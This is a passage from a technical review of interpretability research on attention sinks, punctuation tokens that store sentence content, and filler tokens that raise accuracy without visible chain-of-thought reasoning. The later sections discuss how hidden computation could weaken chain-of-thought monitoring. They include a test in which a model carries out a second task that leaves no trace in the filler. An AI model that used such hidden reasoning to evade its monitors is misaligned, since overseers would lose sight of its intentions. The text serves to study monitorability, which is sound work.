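Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found sinks that form much later than the first token's. They fed long written solutions to mathematics problems into 11 model families. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 behaved normally until layer 22, where a feed-forward block turned their state vectors to almost exactly the same direction as the first token's and made the vectors far longer.

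These secondary sinks lasted between 2 and 22 layers and drew less attention than the first token. They could occur anywhere in the text, usually at uninformative tokens, and appeared in several Qwen families but not in CodeLlama. They were stronger in models trained extensively on mathematics, which led Wong and colleagues to suggest that the sinks support reasoning, but their effect on the model's output is still unknown. The choice of layer matters for a monitor at such a position, because a probe would read an ordinary state at layer 20 and something close to the first token's state a few layers later.

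### Signals the output matrix barely reads

A researcher inspecting these positions with a logit lens could miss most of what is there. Cancedda split the unembedding matrix of Meta's LLaMa2 models into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix responds to it. Cancedda calls the 5% of directions with the smallest values "dark", which is 256 of 5,120 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

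If a state has a component of 1,000 along a direction whose singular value is 0.001, multiplying by the unembedding matrix changes the vocabulary scores by only 1. A component of 10 along a direction with a singular value of 1 changes them by 10. The logit lens uses the same matrix, so even a huge component along a direction with a tiny singular value barely alters its list of tokens. Attention heads and linear probes have their own weights, so they can still detect it.

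Cancedda found that the main use of dark directions is the attention sink. The initial idea had been that they might hold long-range information about the text without interfering with the next word. An early feed-forward block writes a long, almost entirely dark vector at the first token, and it stays there until the last few layers. When Cancedda removed dark components after that block, the model responded to a prompt about bear watching in Alaska with strings of numbers. When Cancedda removed other directions and kept the dark ones, the model still wrote fluent text about grizzly bears.

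Cancedda then swapped components between different texts at the same position instead of deleting them. The first token's state is the same in every text, so the swap changed only the states of later tokens. The sharp loss of accuracy tied to the dark directions disappeared, and it returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token. This also suggests that prediction depends little on text-specific dark content at later positions, although averaging over about 13,000 tokens could hide occasional uses.

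Some later tokens that drew steady attention had strongly dark states from about layer 13 on, but those states pointed in different directions from the first token's. Cancedda could not determine whether these tokens were extra sinks or had some other function. The experiments covered only LLaMa2 models before their safety training.

### Telling a drain from a store

The first thing to measure is the length of the sink's value vector. Fesser and colleagues proved that when a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, its output can be close to zero only if the value there is close to zero. They trained a small model to suppress its output for certain tokens, and it learned a sink with a value near zero. A model trained to copy one token's content to every position learned a sink with a value of normal length. They found both kinds in the giant DINOv2 image model, with short values mostly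 in early and middle layers and values of normal length deeper in the network.

A sink with a long value vector might still contribute the same thing for every prompt. The table lists the expected result of three interventions in each case.

| Change at the sink | Drain | Same update for every prompt | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set its value to zero | Little effect | Output changes | Output changes |
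| Use its value from another prompt | Little effect | Little effect | Output shifts toward the other prompt |
| Block attention to it | Output changes | Output changes | Output changes |

Blocking attention to a sink disturbs the model even if the sink holds no information, because the attention then has to go to other positions. Only the swap test isolates whether a position stores information, and the filler dots that Brauer and colleagues transplanted passed it. Zhang and colleagues' clusters and probes show that some sinks leave a readable mark on other tokens, which is weaker evidence of storage than passing the swap test.

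### How a sink distorts an average

Attention sinks can also dominate a monitor that averages activations over a prompt, because their activation vectors are so long. In the models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied, the first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, and the first token's activation has a norm of 10,000 while the others have a norm of 10. The first token then contributes a vector of norm 10 to the average, while a single token with evidence of a dangerous request contributes one of norm 0.01.

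The first token's contribution to the average depends on the length of the prompt, so a linear probe's constant term can't fully cancel it across prompts of different lengths. For example, a value of 10,000 in the first token's state adds 100 to the average of a 100-token prompt but 1 to that of a 10,000-token prompt. A probe trained on such averages could respond partly to length. Additional sinks at delimiters would make the average vary with punctuation as well.

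Leaving out the first token removes the most predictable part of the distortion. Rescaling every state to the same length before averaging also handles sinks that appear later in the text. But if a full stop acts as a sink and also stores information, rescaling shrinks that information along with everything else outside the few extreme channels.

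## Punctuation marks that hold the content of a sentence

A full stop is the first position where a language model can attend to the whole sentence, so it would be a convenient place to store a summary. But some full stops act as attention sinks, and those with massive activations give later attention heads nearly identical inputs, so they can convey little about the sentences they end.

### Sentiment at commas

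In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave short stories about two people to Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. In one story, John hates parties and Mark loves them. Both are invited to a gala, and the text ends at "John feels very". The model should prefer "nervous" to "excited" as the next word.

The heads that mattered most for this choice attended mainly to the comma after "John hates parties" and less to the words. To find out what information the comma held, the researchers replaced value vectors with those from a story in which John loves parties. They held the attention weights fixed so the model couldn't compensate by attending elsewhere. Replacing the values for the whole phrase and its comma shrank the gap between the two answers' scores by 75%. Replacing only the words shrank it by 38%, and replacing only the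 commas shrank it by 37%. The commas therefore held information about the particular story, and the model relied on them about as much as on the words.

This reliance increased as more text followed the full stop. Tigges and colleagues ended each preference with a full stop, then inserted irrelevant sentences, such as ones about a red hat and a bicycle. With no insertion, swapping the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the words before them. The ratio rose to 0.63 with 10 irrelevant tokens, 0.92 with 18 and 1.15 with 22.

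The team then tested real film reviews that had a comma anywhere in the text and that the model classified correctly. Erasing the direction that represents sentiment at every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where guessing would give about 50%. Erasing it only at the commas lowered accuracy to 82%, so the commas accounted for almost half the loss. Erasing random directions had almost no effect. Replacing each comma's entire state with an average comma state gave 81%, so the result is less likely to depend on one method of intervention.

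### Whether a statement is true

Sentiment is a coarse property that a single number can represent, but judging whether a statement is true requires the model to combine the statement with facts learned in training. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used activation patching on statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which becomes true if "Toronto" replaces "Chicago". In LLaMA-2-13B, one group of hidden states that influenced the model's true-or-false answer was at the last word of the statement and the punctuation mark after it.

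A probe at the last word could succeed partly by recognising the word. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, avoids this by reading the full stop in pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The final token is the same in both, so the score there is exactly at chance before the first layer. By layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single direction ranked true statements above false ones 93.8% of the time on 45 pairs of familiar facts. Attention must have brought the difference to the full stop from earlier positions. When Vicidomini removed the full stop and read the last word, the average score across six models was already slightly above chance before any layer had run.

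The signal was weaker for obscure facts. On a set where the model could complete only 32% of the facts unaided, the figure fell to 79.2%. These decoding results do not establish that the model uses the information at the full stop when it answers.

For a monitor designer, a punctuation mark's position after the statement may matter more than which mark it is. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) changed the last token of a prompt from a colon to a full stop and found nearly the same truth direction, especially in later layers.

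### Deleting the small words

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, measured how much of the preceding text a single token's states contain, whatever the topic. They collect the token's states at every layer, combine them into one vector with a small trained network, and give that vector to a trainable copy of the original model. The copy learns to reconstruct the text that came before the token. The score for token i is

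C_i = −log P(w_1, …, w_{i−1} | e_i)

where e_i is the combined vector and w_1 to w_{i−1} are the preceding tokens. A low score means the copy found the true text likely, so the states must have contained a lot of information about it.

On fragments of Wikipedia articles, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores in every OPT, Phi and Llama model tested, and nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use the less meaningful tokens to collect context. The score alone can't confirm this, because it shows only that the context is decodable.

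They therefore deleted such tokens from the input and retested four models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on MMLU and BABILong-4k. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. BABILong-4k scatters a few relevant facts through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. Before the deletion, the models scored between 36% and 43% on both. The table gives the range of accuracy lost across the four models, in percentage points.

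| Removed from the input | Loss on MMLU | Loss on BABILong-4k |
|---|---|---|
| All stopwords (common words such as "the", "and", "in") | 3.0 to 6.5 | 4.0 to 8.6 |
| All punctuation | 0.7 to 1.4 | 2.9 to 5.1 |
| Articles only | 0.6 to 1.5 | −0.1 to 3.4 |
| Stopwords and punctuation chosen by GPT-4o | 1.6 to 3.1 | 2.8 to 6.1 |

Razzhigaev and colleagues say that deleting commas is especially harmful, but they tested commas only together with all other punctuation. Deleting punctuation did more harm in the long texts, which fits the finding that Pythia relied more on full stops as distance grew. Deleting articles made no difference to one model, Llama 3 8B, on BABILong-4k.

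Deletion also changes the grammar. "Mary left. John stayed" becomes "Mary left John stayed", and a model might misread that sentence even if it never stored anything at the full stop. The GPT-4o condition was meant to rule this out by removing only tokens the text didn't need. But GPT-4o's instructions allowed it to remove the least important tokens even where removing them all would change the meaning. On BABILong-4k, its selective deletions reduced the performance of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly more than deleting every stopword and punctuation mark did. If the loss of storage positions caused the drop, deleting fewer of them should have reduced performance less.

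### Hiding text from later positions

*SepLLM* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) leaves the text intact but restricts attention. In its version of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each position can attend only to the first three tokens, the nearest 256 tokens and all earlier separators (punctuation marks and line breaks). If separators hold summaries of the text before them, the model should still perform well.

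Without any retraining, the restricted model scored 77.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while keeping less than half of the keys and values. The original model scored 77.8%. When Chen and colleagues also hid the distant separators, and widened the window of nearby tokens to keep the cache the same size, accuracy fell to about 71%. Keeping every fourth distant token instead of the separators gave between 72% and 73%. Separators were therefore more useful to the model than an equal share of arbitrary tokens, and bad grammar cannot explain the difference.

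Other explanations remain. The prompt contained eight worked examples before the problem, so most of the hidden text probably belonged to the examples. The model scored close to 70% even when it could see only the nearest 256 tokens and the first three, which suggests it didn't need much from the rest. Hiding the separators may also have hurt the model by removing attention sinks, even if the separators stored nothing. The model kept its main sink because the first three tokens stayed visible, but it may have lost others.

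Chen and colleagues also hid one sentence in a long text and asked the models to retrieve it. The restricted models usually succeeded, even though the sentence's own words were outside the window. But in the versions tested, the first and last layers could still attend to the whole text, so the models may have read the sentence directly. This makes the result weaker evidence for summaries at separators.

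### Zeroing everything except the punctuation

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) asked whether punctuation is necessary or sufficient for a model's answer. They trained three small models to answer logic questions with True, False or Unknown. One prompt was "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?"

The necessity test sets the states at the two full stops and the question mark to zero at one layer, then runs the remaining layers. If the model can no longer answer True, those three states were necessary. The sufficiency test zeroes every state except those three. If the model still answers True, they contained all the information required from that layer on. Chauhan and colleagues ran both tests at each layer over many prompts and measured accuracy.

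In GPT-2 Small, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers (layers 7 to 11, counting from zero). In a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, it was both in one of the 24 layers, the first. In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, it was sufficient in layers 12, 15 and 17, but no layer met both conditions.

Testing the marks separately in GPT-2 gave a more detailed picture:

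- The model needed the full stops in layers 0 to 4, but they were not sufficient there.
- In layer 7, the full stops alone were sufficient, and so was the question mark alone.
- From layer 8 to layer 11, the question mark alone was still sufficient.

Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7. That would explain why either was enough at that layer, but they did not test this movement directly, for instance by preventing the question mark from attending to the full stops.

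The late-layer results may also have a simpler explanation. The question mark ends the example prompt, so if the retrained GPT-2 produces its answer from that position, the question mark's state in layer 11 is close to the answer. Zeroing it would then destroy the output whether or not the model uses punctuation for storage. The results for full stops are more direct evidence about storage.

Zeroed states never occur in normal use, and one result suggests that this matters. GPT-2 answered well when every state in layer 4 except the question mark's was set to zero. Chauhan and colleagues then kept the full stops at zero and restored a growing share of the other tokens, from one in 15 up to four in five. Accuracy gradually fell, although the model had more of its original information. They think the other tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the cause, a score obtained with nearly all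 positions at zero is weak evidence of how the model divides its attention when every state is intact.

### Swapping the first full stop

Swapping states between prompts avoids replacing them with zeros. Chauhan and colleagues used one prompt that begins "Dave is nice." and another that begins "Ben is purple." They replaced the state at the first prompt's first full stop with the corresponding state from the second, then asked "Is Ben purple?" The first prompt's text doesn't mention Ben before the question, so an answer of True suggests that the full stop's replacement state contained the fact.

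When the first sentence's full stop was swapped in DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the second prompt was just above 20% in the early layers, jumped to around 60% at layer 4 and fell back to 20%. In GPT-2, the effect also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the sentence's words but not its full stop worked well in the earliest layers and stopped working around the layer where the full stop's effect peaked. This fits a transfer of information from the words to the full stop. The narrow peak suggests that the full stop passes the information on more than it stores it. Swaps after layer 4 left most answers unchanged, perhaps because later positions had already received the information.

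The swap barely affected Gemma. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that models with longer context windows rely less on punctuation, but their own comparison lists a shorter window for Gemma (8,000 tokens) than for DeepSeek (16,000), which contradicts that explanation. They also mention that Gemma was trained partly to imitate a larger model. Retraining changed all of GPT-2's weights but only a small set of added weights in the other two models, so GPT-2 had more opportunity to adapt to these short, uniform prompts.

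The first full stop may also be unusual. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) found that in some texts, all but the first and last few layers added almost nothing to the state at the first full stop. For later tokens, that position worked like the marker that opens a text. This happened even when the mark did not end a sentence, as in the abbreviation "St." If Gemma's first full stop behaves this way, it would hold little of the sentence before it, and the swap would fail even if later full stops store summaries.

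### Recovering a whole sentence from one state

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models with up to 27 billion parameters, without specially training them. They took one layer's state at a full stop and trained a separate six-layer transformer to reconstruct the preceding sentence or list from that state alone. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word was right and in order.

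For sentences such as "The captain helped the baker.", the decoder was right every time, including about who helped whom, in all seven models and at all five depths tested. Its accuracy was usually above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and typically above 50% for longer sentences with varied grammar.

The decoder had learned a restricted vocabulary, so it needed less information than it would for an arbitrary sentence. The simple sentences came from 80 nouns and 16 verbs, which allow 102,400 combinations, so identifying one takes about 17 bits. Identifying a list of five different nouns from a vocabulary of 300 takes about 41 bits. Both amounts are small compared with the 2,880 numbers in a state of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b. But the decoder's results show that a full stop can hold an ordered record of words as well as a general impression such as positive sentiment.

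McCoy and colleagues then described how the state encodes that record. They give each word a vector f and each role in the sentence a vector r, and combine the two with the tensor product ⊗, which multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. The state s at the full stop is approximately

s ≈ W(f_captain ⊗ r_subject + f_helped ⊗ r_verb + f_baker ⊗ r_object) + b

where W and b convert the sum into the model's own coordinates. Swapping the captain and the baker changes the pairs and therefore the state, which would not happen if the state were just a sum of word vectors. The researchers fit f, r, W and b to the states without showing them to the decoder. When they gave the decoder states computed from this formula for the simple sentences, it still reconstructed every one.

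For complex sentences, roles based on word order worked better than roles based on grammar, even when the researchers retrained the decoder to produce a grammatical analysis. The states at these full stops seemed to reflect the order of the words more than their grammatical structure.

The formula also allows precise edits. Subtracting W(f_baker ⊗ r_object) from the state and adding W(f_poet ⊗ r_object) changes "baker" to "poet". McCoy and colleagues made 1,000 such replacements in lists of five nouns and 1,000 in sentences with two clauses. The decoder produced the edited text almost as often as it had correctly reconstructed unedited text.

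In these experiments, however, the newly trained decoder rather than the language model read the full stop. To test what a model uses, the researchers edited states inside GPT-OSS while it did tasks such as rewriting a sentence in the passive voice. Their full edits changed a word's representation at its own position and every later one, and the model's answer changed as intended in about 90% of cases on average.

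They then repeated the edits only at the positions of the words involved. Replacing one word with another worked almost as well as before, so GPT-OSS appeared to identify words mostly from their own positions, even though later states also encoded them. Moving a word to a different role, such as making "polite" describe the economists instead of the tourists, worked much less well. Information about sentence structure was spread across more positions, but the experiment did not show how much of it the model took from the full stop. The inputs were also short. In Pythia, full stops mattered more than the words only when other text came between the sentence and the question, so GPT-OSS might rely on them more in a long document.

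## Filler tokens that raise accuracy without visible reasoning

Full stops are common in ordinary text, so a model has many chances during training to learn to store information there. Researchers have also tested whether a model can use low-information positions that they add. They put a fixed sequence of filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between a question and its answer, and stop the model from writing out any reasoning. The sequence is the same for every question, so it can't contain a hint. If accuracy still rises, the extra positions have helped in a way that isn't visible in the text.

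Models usually solve hard problems better when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Developers commonly monitor these steps for signs of bad intentions, assuming that a model has to write down the reasoning that matters. This safety method would be weaker if filler tokens could raise accuracy without visible reasoning.

### No gain in 2023

The first results supported that assumption. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Anthropic's Claude filler in place of a chain of thought, and Claude did no better than when it answered immediately. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, then asked models to write unrelated text such as "a b c d e" before solving a maths problem. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit.

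These failures could mean that transformers cannot use filler at all, or that these models had never learned to. The tests may also have used the wrong kind of problem, because extra positions can help with only some kinds.

### More parallel work, but no more depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the output of earlier layers. If a model computes a result in layer 40 at one dot, the next dot can use that result only from layer 41 on. Extra dots let the model run more computations in parallel, but they don't increase the number of dependent steps it can do in sequence. A chain of thought does, because each result the model writes down returns to the first layer as a new token, and the model can use all its layers again to build on it.

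Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, express this limit through the complexity class TC⁰. It contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve if their size grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n. The circuits may use gates that check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that a transformer that answers at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the number of filler tokens is itself a polynomial in n, the size of the equivalent circuit becomes

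poly(poly(n)) = poly(n)

and its depth stays constant. A transformer with filler is therefore still confined to TC⁰, whereas one with a long enough chain of thought is not.

Within TC⁰, filler can still make a difference. In the task 3SUM, the model receives a list of items made of digits and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, keeping only the last digit of each sum. Take the items 05, 75, 22 and 13. They form six pairs, so a model could solve the problem with six dots:

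1. In one layer, each dot attends to one pair and adds it up. The dot for 22 and 13 gets 35.
2. In the next layer, each dot looks for a third item that brings its sum to 00. The dot with 35 finds 75, since 3 + 7 and 5 + 5 both end in zero.
3. The answer position attends to all the dots and prints "True" if any of them found a match.

The model processes all the dots in parallel. A list of 12 items contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so with one dot per pair the model can cover every triple in the same few layers.

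Tracking five cups through a thousand rearrangements is the opposite kind of task, because each move acts on the arrangement left by the earlier ones. A model could save steps by merging neighbouring moves in pairs, then merging the results, but a thousand moves would still take ten rounds and a million would take twenty. A model with a fixed number of layers can only complete a limited number of rounds, so a long enough sequence will exceed that limit, and adding more dots doesn't raise it. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, this problem lies outside TC⁰, as does working out whether two points in a network are connected.

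### Models that learned to use dots

Pfau and colleagues trained a small Llama model, with four layers and 34 million parameters, from scratch on 3SUM. It reached 100% accuracy with filler dots but did much worse without them, even after five times as many training steps. The gap widened as the lists grew to 12 items.

In a second task, the model had to count pairs that add up to zero after every digit had been shifted by an amount revealed only at the end of the list, so it couldn't count the pairs as it read. With filler, the model reached 94% accuracy.

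The model learned to use the dots only under close supervision. Its training data mixed dotted examples with written solutions that broke the problem into independent pairs, as in the steps above. Written solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones did not teach it to use filler effectively. Most human reasoning also builds on earlier steps, so Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, though the architecture did not rule it out.

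*Think Before You Speak* (Goyal et al., 2024) had found something similar with pause tokens, special tokens added to give a model more computation before it answers. Pause tokens helped models trained to use them but not standard pretrained models that first encountered them at test time.

### Gains without special training

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, December 2025) reported that many recent models benefit from filler without any such training. The main test used 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests, and each prompt contained ten solved examples. Anthropic's interface lets users write the beginning of the model's reply (prefilling). Greenblatt started each reply with "Answer:", so the model had to continue with a number.

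Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.2% of the problems when it answered at once and 51.0% when the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem. On generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations, adding the numbers 1 to 30 raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 56.5%, and adding 1 to 100 raised it to 58.7%. The benefit shrank with longer counts, and accuracy was 55.5% with the numbers 1 to 1,000.

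Greenblatt tested whether filler raised accuracy only because a longer prompt led the model to take the task more seriously. When Opus 4.5 was told it would get filler to help it process the problem but got none, its accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as the no-filler baseline. Accuracy was 50.4% with unexplained filler and 51.1% with filler described as a distraction. The tokens themselves made the difference, and the choice of tokens mattered little, since dots and placeholder Latin worked about as well as numbers.

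Repeating the problem five times raised Opus 4.5's score to 51.2%, and for weaker models repetition usually worked better than filler. Claude 3 Opus was the oldest model to benefit measurably, going from 19.2% to 21.9% with repeats, so some models had the ability well before anyone noticed it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from either method. Greenblatt points out that filler might help only with arithmetic. Most of the competition problems also require arithmetic, so the ability may be narrower than the variety of problems suggests.

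A second set of tests, in Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), relied more on recalling facts. One question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on questions with two such steps and from 18% to 34% on questions with three. Opus 4's accuracy rose from 17% to 31% with two steps but only from 5% to 7% with three. With four steps, every model was at or near chance.

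A model with dozens of layers can easily perform two or three dependent steps, so these gains don't conflict with the TC⁰ limit, which applies to problems whose chains of steps keep growing. Extra positions might help with a short chain by letting a model retrieve the first fact more reliably, or look up several candidates for the second at once. Greenblatt found that models did better at adding up several unrelated facts, which they can recall in parallel, than at following chains with the same number of facts, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had expected.

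The Gemini results are less reliable than the Claude results. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt discouraged it with 20 solved examples and a prefilled reply, and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the interface returning the text. In the first set of tests, filler cut the model's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 53.2% to 31.8%, which suggests that this way of testing it is unreliable.

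### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) made the broadest comparison, in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They tested whether filler improves accuracy, whether the choice of filler matters, and whether the best filler varies by model. Their three tasks, with 1,000 problems each, were multiplying two four-digit numbers, evaluating arithmetic expressions like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a snippet of code. The 17 fillers included number sequences, lists of animals and colours, the alphabet, dots and random tokens, all trimmed to roughly the same number of tokens.

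Where they could, the researchers placed the filler at the start of the model's reply, followed by "Answer:", so the model could produce only the number. The solved examples in the prompt contained the same filler, and the baseline used the same examples without it.

All 13 models then took the two number tasks with ten examples and a filler count from 1 to 100 (about 200 tokens). The table shows accuracy with and without the filler for eight of the ten models that allow prefilling.

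| Model | Arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
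| GLM-5 | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |

On arithmetic, only the three closed models from Anthropic and Google clearly improved. Several open-weight models improved on multiplication instead. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler helps only when a model can already do a task fairly well without it, which would explain why models that started near 12% on arithmetic gained so little. But DeepSeek V3.2 started with higher accuracy than Sonnet 4.5 and gained nothing, so initial skill can't be the whole explanation.

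Counting was a poor filler for Qwen3-235B, but other fillers helped it, depending on how many solved examples the prompt included. At one filler length, only four of the 17 kinds improved its multiplication when the prompt had no examples, and average accuracy fell by 1.8 points. With ten examples, all 17 improved it, by 2.1 points on average. The kinds that lowered accuracy most without examples tended to raise it most with five or ten. Opus 4.5 was much less sensitive to the choice of filler, since almost every filler raised its accuracy and none reduced it.

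Some of this sensitivity has little to do with reasoning. Lists of animals or fruits cut the multiplication accuracy of another model, Qwen3.5-397B, from 90.6% to almost zero because the model abandoned the required format and wrote long replies. Milder changes in how a model responds could also account for some of the differences between fillers elsewhere.

### Models whose answers can't be prefilled

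Opus 4.6 appears to have gained far more than any model in the table, rising from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues mark this 30-point gain as possibly inflated and exclude it when they report 13 points as the largest gain in their study.

The interface for Opus 4.6 doesn't allow prefilling, so the model had to produce the filler itself. It often ignored the instructions and wrote out its reasoning, and the researchers discarded those replies. Because models tend to reason openly on harder problems, the remaining replies were mostly answers to easier ones. When asked for counting filler, Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about 90% of the time, so its score may be based on as little as a tenth of the problems.

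Results from Opus 4.5 give an idea of how large this selection effect can be. In one setting, it reasoned openly in 61% of its replies and got 67.4% of the remaining arithmetic problems right. When prefilling cut the share of replies with open reasoning to less than 1%, its accuracy was between 57% and 58%. Selection had added about ten percentage points, nearly as much as filler tokens did.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow prefilling either. With filler, GPT-5.2 gained 3.0 points on arithmetic and lost 2.3 on multiplication. GPT-5.5 was already close to perfect on both tasks, so filler could hardly improve its scores.

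### A second task that leaves no trace

If filler gives a model room for extra work, the model might use it for something other than answering the question. Baherwani and colleagues tested this by instructing the model, in the multiplication task, to print "N/A" instead of the product x whenever x met a condition. Nothing in the filler shows whether the model has checked the condition. The conditions, from easiest to hardest, were that x is odd, that x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and that 4x leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

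With filler, Opus 4.5 correctly printed "N/A" for 44.5% of odd products, up from 33.5%, and was as accurate as before on the other multiplications. Its gains on the harder conditions were not significant (8.7% to 10.0%, and 0.3% to 1.2%).

Qwen3-235B went from never printing "N/A" to printing it for 98.8% of odd products and 39.0% of products that met the second condition. But its accuracy on the remaining multiplications fell from about 69% to 52% in the first case and from about 70% to 45% in the second. The researchers suspect that it learned a shortcut that hurt its performance on the main task.

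Even the Opus result is limited, because a model can use shortcuts to check the conditions. A product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, so a model can check the easiest condition from the last digit of each factor, without multiplying. On the third condition, where the shortcut is much longer, filler made almost no difference. The test therefore shows that Opus 4.5 can use filler to do a small extra check alongside its main task, but not that it can use filler to pursue a complicated goal. Baherwani and colleagues, who gave the model its second task openly in the prompt, also state that they are not claiming that filler lets a model evade a monitor in a realistic case of misbehaviour.

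### Attempts to strengthen the effect by training

A model can process a prefilled sequence all at once, but it has to generate its own tokens one at a time. This makes a written chain of thought slow and expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to want models that can reason without one. Baherwani and colleagues therefore tested whether training would make Qwen3-235B better at using filler tokens.

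The researchers first used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct products and letting it choose its own filler. On multiplication, it settled within about 30 training steps on the NATO phonetic alphabet, colours and fruits. Training made the model better at multiplication, raising its accuracy without filler or examples from 42.0% to 66.5%, but did not make it better at using filler. In a later test on 10,000 problems, it got 73.6% right with random numbers as filler and 73.2% with no filler, which was not a significant difference.

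Training Qwen to imitate filler written by Opus 4.5 also failed. Qwen learned to reproduce the sequences, and its accuracy without filler improved, but producing filler before the answer did not raise accuracy further. This makes sense if the benefit to Opus comes from its internal states, because the filler text contains nothing about those states for another model to learn from.

In further experiments, the researchers rewarded the model for working on a second question inside its written reasoning about a first. The model found other ways to earn the reward and never hid useful work on the second question there. These results come from one model and a few training methods, so they are weak evidence of what a developer with more resources could achieve. Pfau and colleagues did teach a small model to use dots, but only by showing it how to divide the work.

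### Does the filler work on the question?

A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the model computes anything at the filler positions, because adding tokens also changes the position of every later token and gives attention heads more positions to attend to.

Zeru Shi and colleagues, in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), attribute the benefit of meaningless tokens to a shift in the activations of the feed-forward blocks. They reproduced the gains by changing the activations directly during inference. If such a shift is enough, the model need not use the filler to work on the question. The filler may only put the model into a state in which its ordinary computation works better.

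Baherwani and colleagues found a case where the model can't have used the filler positions to work on the question. Qwen3-235B, given no solved examples, got 57.3% of multiplications right without filler and 60.9% with a counting sequence as filler. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier, so that no information about the two numbers could reach them, accuracy was still 60.7%. They suggest that the gain came from changes in position or in how the model distributes its attention. For example, attention heads might have used the filler as additional attention sinks, which absorb attention that isn't needed elsewhere.

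When they blocked only the filler's access to the question, most of the gain again remained. That is weaker evidence, because other tokens between the question and the filler could have passed the information on. The results also vary between runs. In these narrower tests, the same model's accuracy without filler or examples was about 42% instead of 57%, so small differences between conditions don't mean much.

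Filler helped Opus 4.5 mainly when it came after the question. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication problem raised accuracy from 71.8% to 80.7%, but putting the same filler first gave only 73.4%. On arithmetic, filler after the problem raised accuracy from 45.8% to 52.5%, while filler before it gave 44.2%. If the model benefited only from having more tokens in the prompt, filler before the question should help as well. The causal mask prevents computation at those earlier positions from using the question, though the answer position can still attend to them.

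One would expect this result if Opus 4.5 processes the question at the filler positions, but it isn't conclusive. Filler placed after the question, unlike filler placed before it, also separates the question from the answer, and a general shift in activations could depend on that separation too. The cache transplants by Brauer and colleagues are more direct evidence, because moving the states at a row of dots from one question to another pulled the answer toward the first question. However, those transplants used different models from the one in the blocking experiment. Filler probably helps for more than one reason, and the importance of each may vary with the model, the task and the prompt.

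### How much models can do without writing anything

Models have been getting better at solving problems without visible reasoning, even when they are given no filler tokens, and filler adds modestly to this ability. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, a summary of its tests of new models before release. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

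*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on a test of how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The models that AISI had tested before solved problems that would take such a student at most about six minutes.

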